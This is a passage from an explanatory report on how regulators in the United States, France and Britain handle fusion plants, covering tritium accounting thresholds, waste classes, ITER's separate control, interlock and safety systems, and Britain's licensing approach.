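The staff's hybrid option reflected a concern that some future design might be too hazardous for Part 30. The commissioners decided that the staff must alert them if such a design appears. This avoids writing rules for machines that may never exist, but the NRC would have to set the limit when a company already has a design and investors waiting, and criteria set in advance would be harder to relax.

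Several stakeholders told the NRC that its waste rules are out of date. The tables that sort radioactive waste into classes reflect the waste that regulators expected in the early 1980s, and fusion plants may produce large amounts of radioactive substances that the tables omit. The NRC's independent advisory committee on reactors suggested revising the tables. The agency decided to wait, because designers have not yet chosen many of the materials that neutrons will make radioactive. In the meantime, a company would have to show that its waste fits an existing class, or send it to a disposal site that has calculated that someone who accidentally digs it up would receive no more than 0.5 rem a year.

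Keeping track of tritium may be the hardest problem, because it soaks into metal and a plant that breeds it from lithium constantly makes and burns it. Existing rules require an immediate report if 1 curie or more goes missing and people outside the controlled area could be exposed. If a plant with 1 million curies could measure its stock to within 1 percent, the uncertainty would be 10,000 curies, or 10,000 times the reporting threshold. The NRC's emergency rule treats 10,000 curies as enough to give a neighbour a dose of 1 rem.

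Monitors in the ventilation system should detect a large airborne release of tritium long before anyone checks the stock. They would not detect theft, which matters because tritium can be used in nuclear weapons. One state has exempted a company from the low reporting threshold, and the NRC asked for comments on whether to raise it nationally. A higher threshold may be unavoidable, since a rule offers no protection if plants cannot comply with it, but it should come with better monitoring of the places where tritium could leave the plant.

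### ITER keeps control and safety apart

French law classifies ITER as a basic nuclear installation, the category that includes the country's power reactors. The government authorised its construction by decree in 2012, after the nuclear regulator reviewed its safety report. ITER's stock of up to 4 kilograms of tritium is four to eight times what companies expect for their plants, which helps explain the stricter treatment.

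ITER's engineers divide its control equipment into three systems, each with its own hardware and network.

| System | What it protects | Example of what it does |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional control, including plasma control | The experiment | Adjusts the magnets, heating and fuel |
| Central interlock system | The machine | Drains a magnet's energy when part of the coil stops superconducting |
| Central safety systems | People and the environment | Close off an area where tritium is leaking |

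The interlock system can override conventional control, and the safety systems can override both. A learned controller could therefore run the plasma without meeting nuclear safety standards, provided that the interlock and safety systems never rely on its data or decisions. ITER's designers also require the vacuum vessel to withstand disruptions, so the safety case does not depend on the plasma controller always succeeding. The interlock and safety systems act as Bloomfield and Rushby's guard on a larger scale, using simple instruments to detect a tritium leak or an overheating coil.

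The French regulator also checks ITER during construction. In January 2022 it refused to let engineers start welding the vacuum vessel together until they answered questions about radiation shielding, the weight on the building's foundations and parts that did not fit as designed. The refusal contributed to ITER's long delays, but the welding would have been very hard to reverse. Under the NRC's draft guidance, the applicant itself inspects the shielding as builders install it.

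### Britain leaves out the nuclear site licence

The United Kingdom decided how to regulate fusion plants before the United States did. Under the Energy Act 2023, a fusion plant does not need the nuclear site licence required for a fission reactor. In England, the Environment Agency issues permits for radioactive material and waste, and the Health and Safety Executive enforces the law on risks to workers and the public. Both agencies also regulated JET, which ran experiments with tritium.

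British employers must reduce all risks as far as is reasonably practicable. The Health and Safety Executive could therefore question a company about a plasma controller that might damage a magnet and injure a worker, even if no radioactive tritium could escape. The law sets no specific standard for such software, so the company would have to persuade inspectors that its precautions were sufficient. STEP, a prototype power plant that the government wants running in Nottinghamshire by about 2040, will be a much harder test of this approach than JET was.
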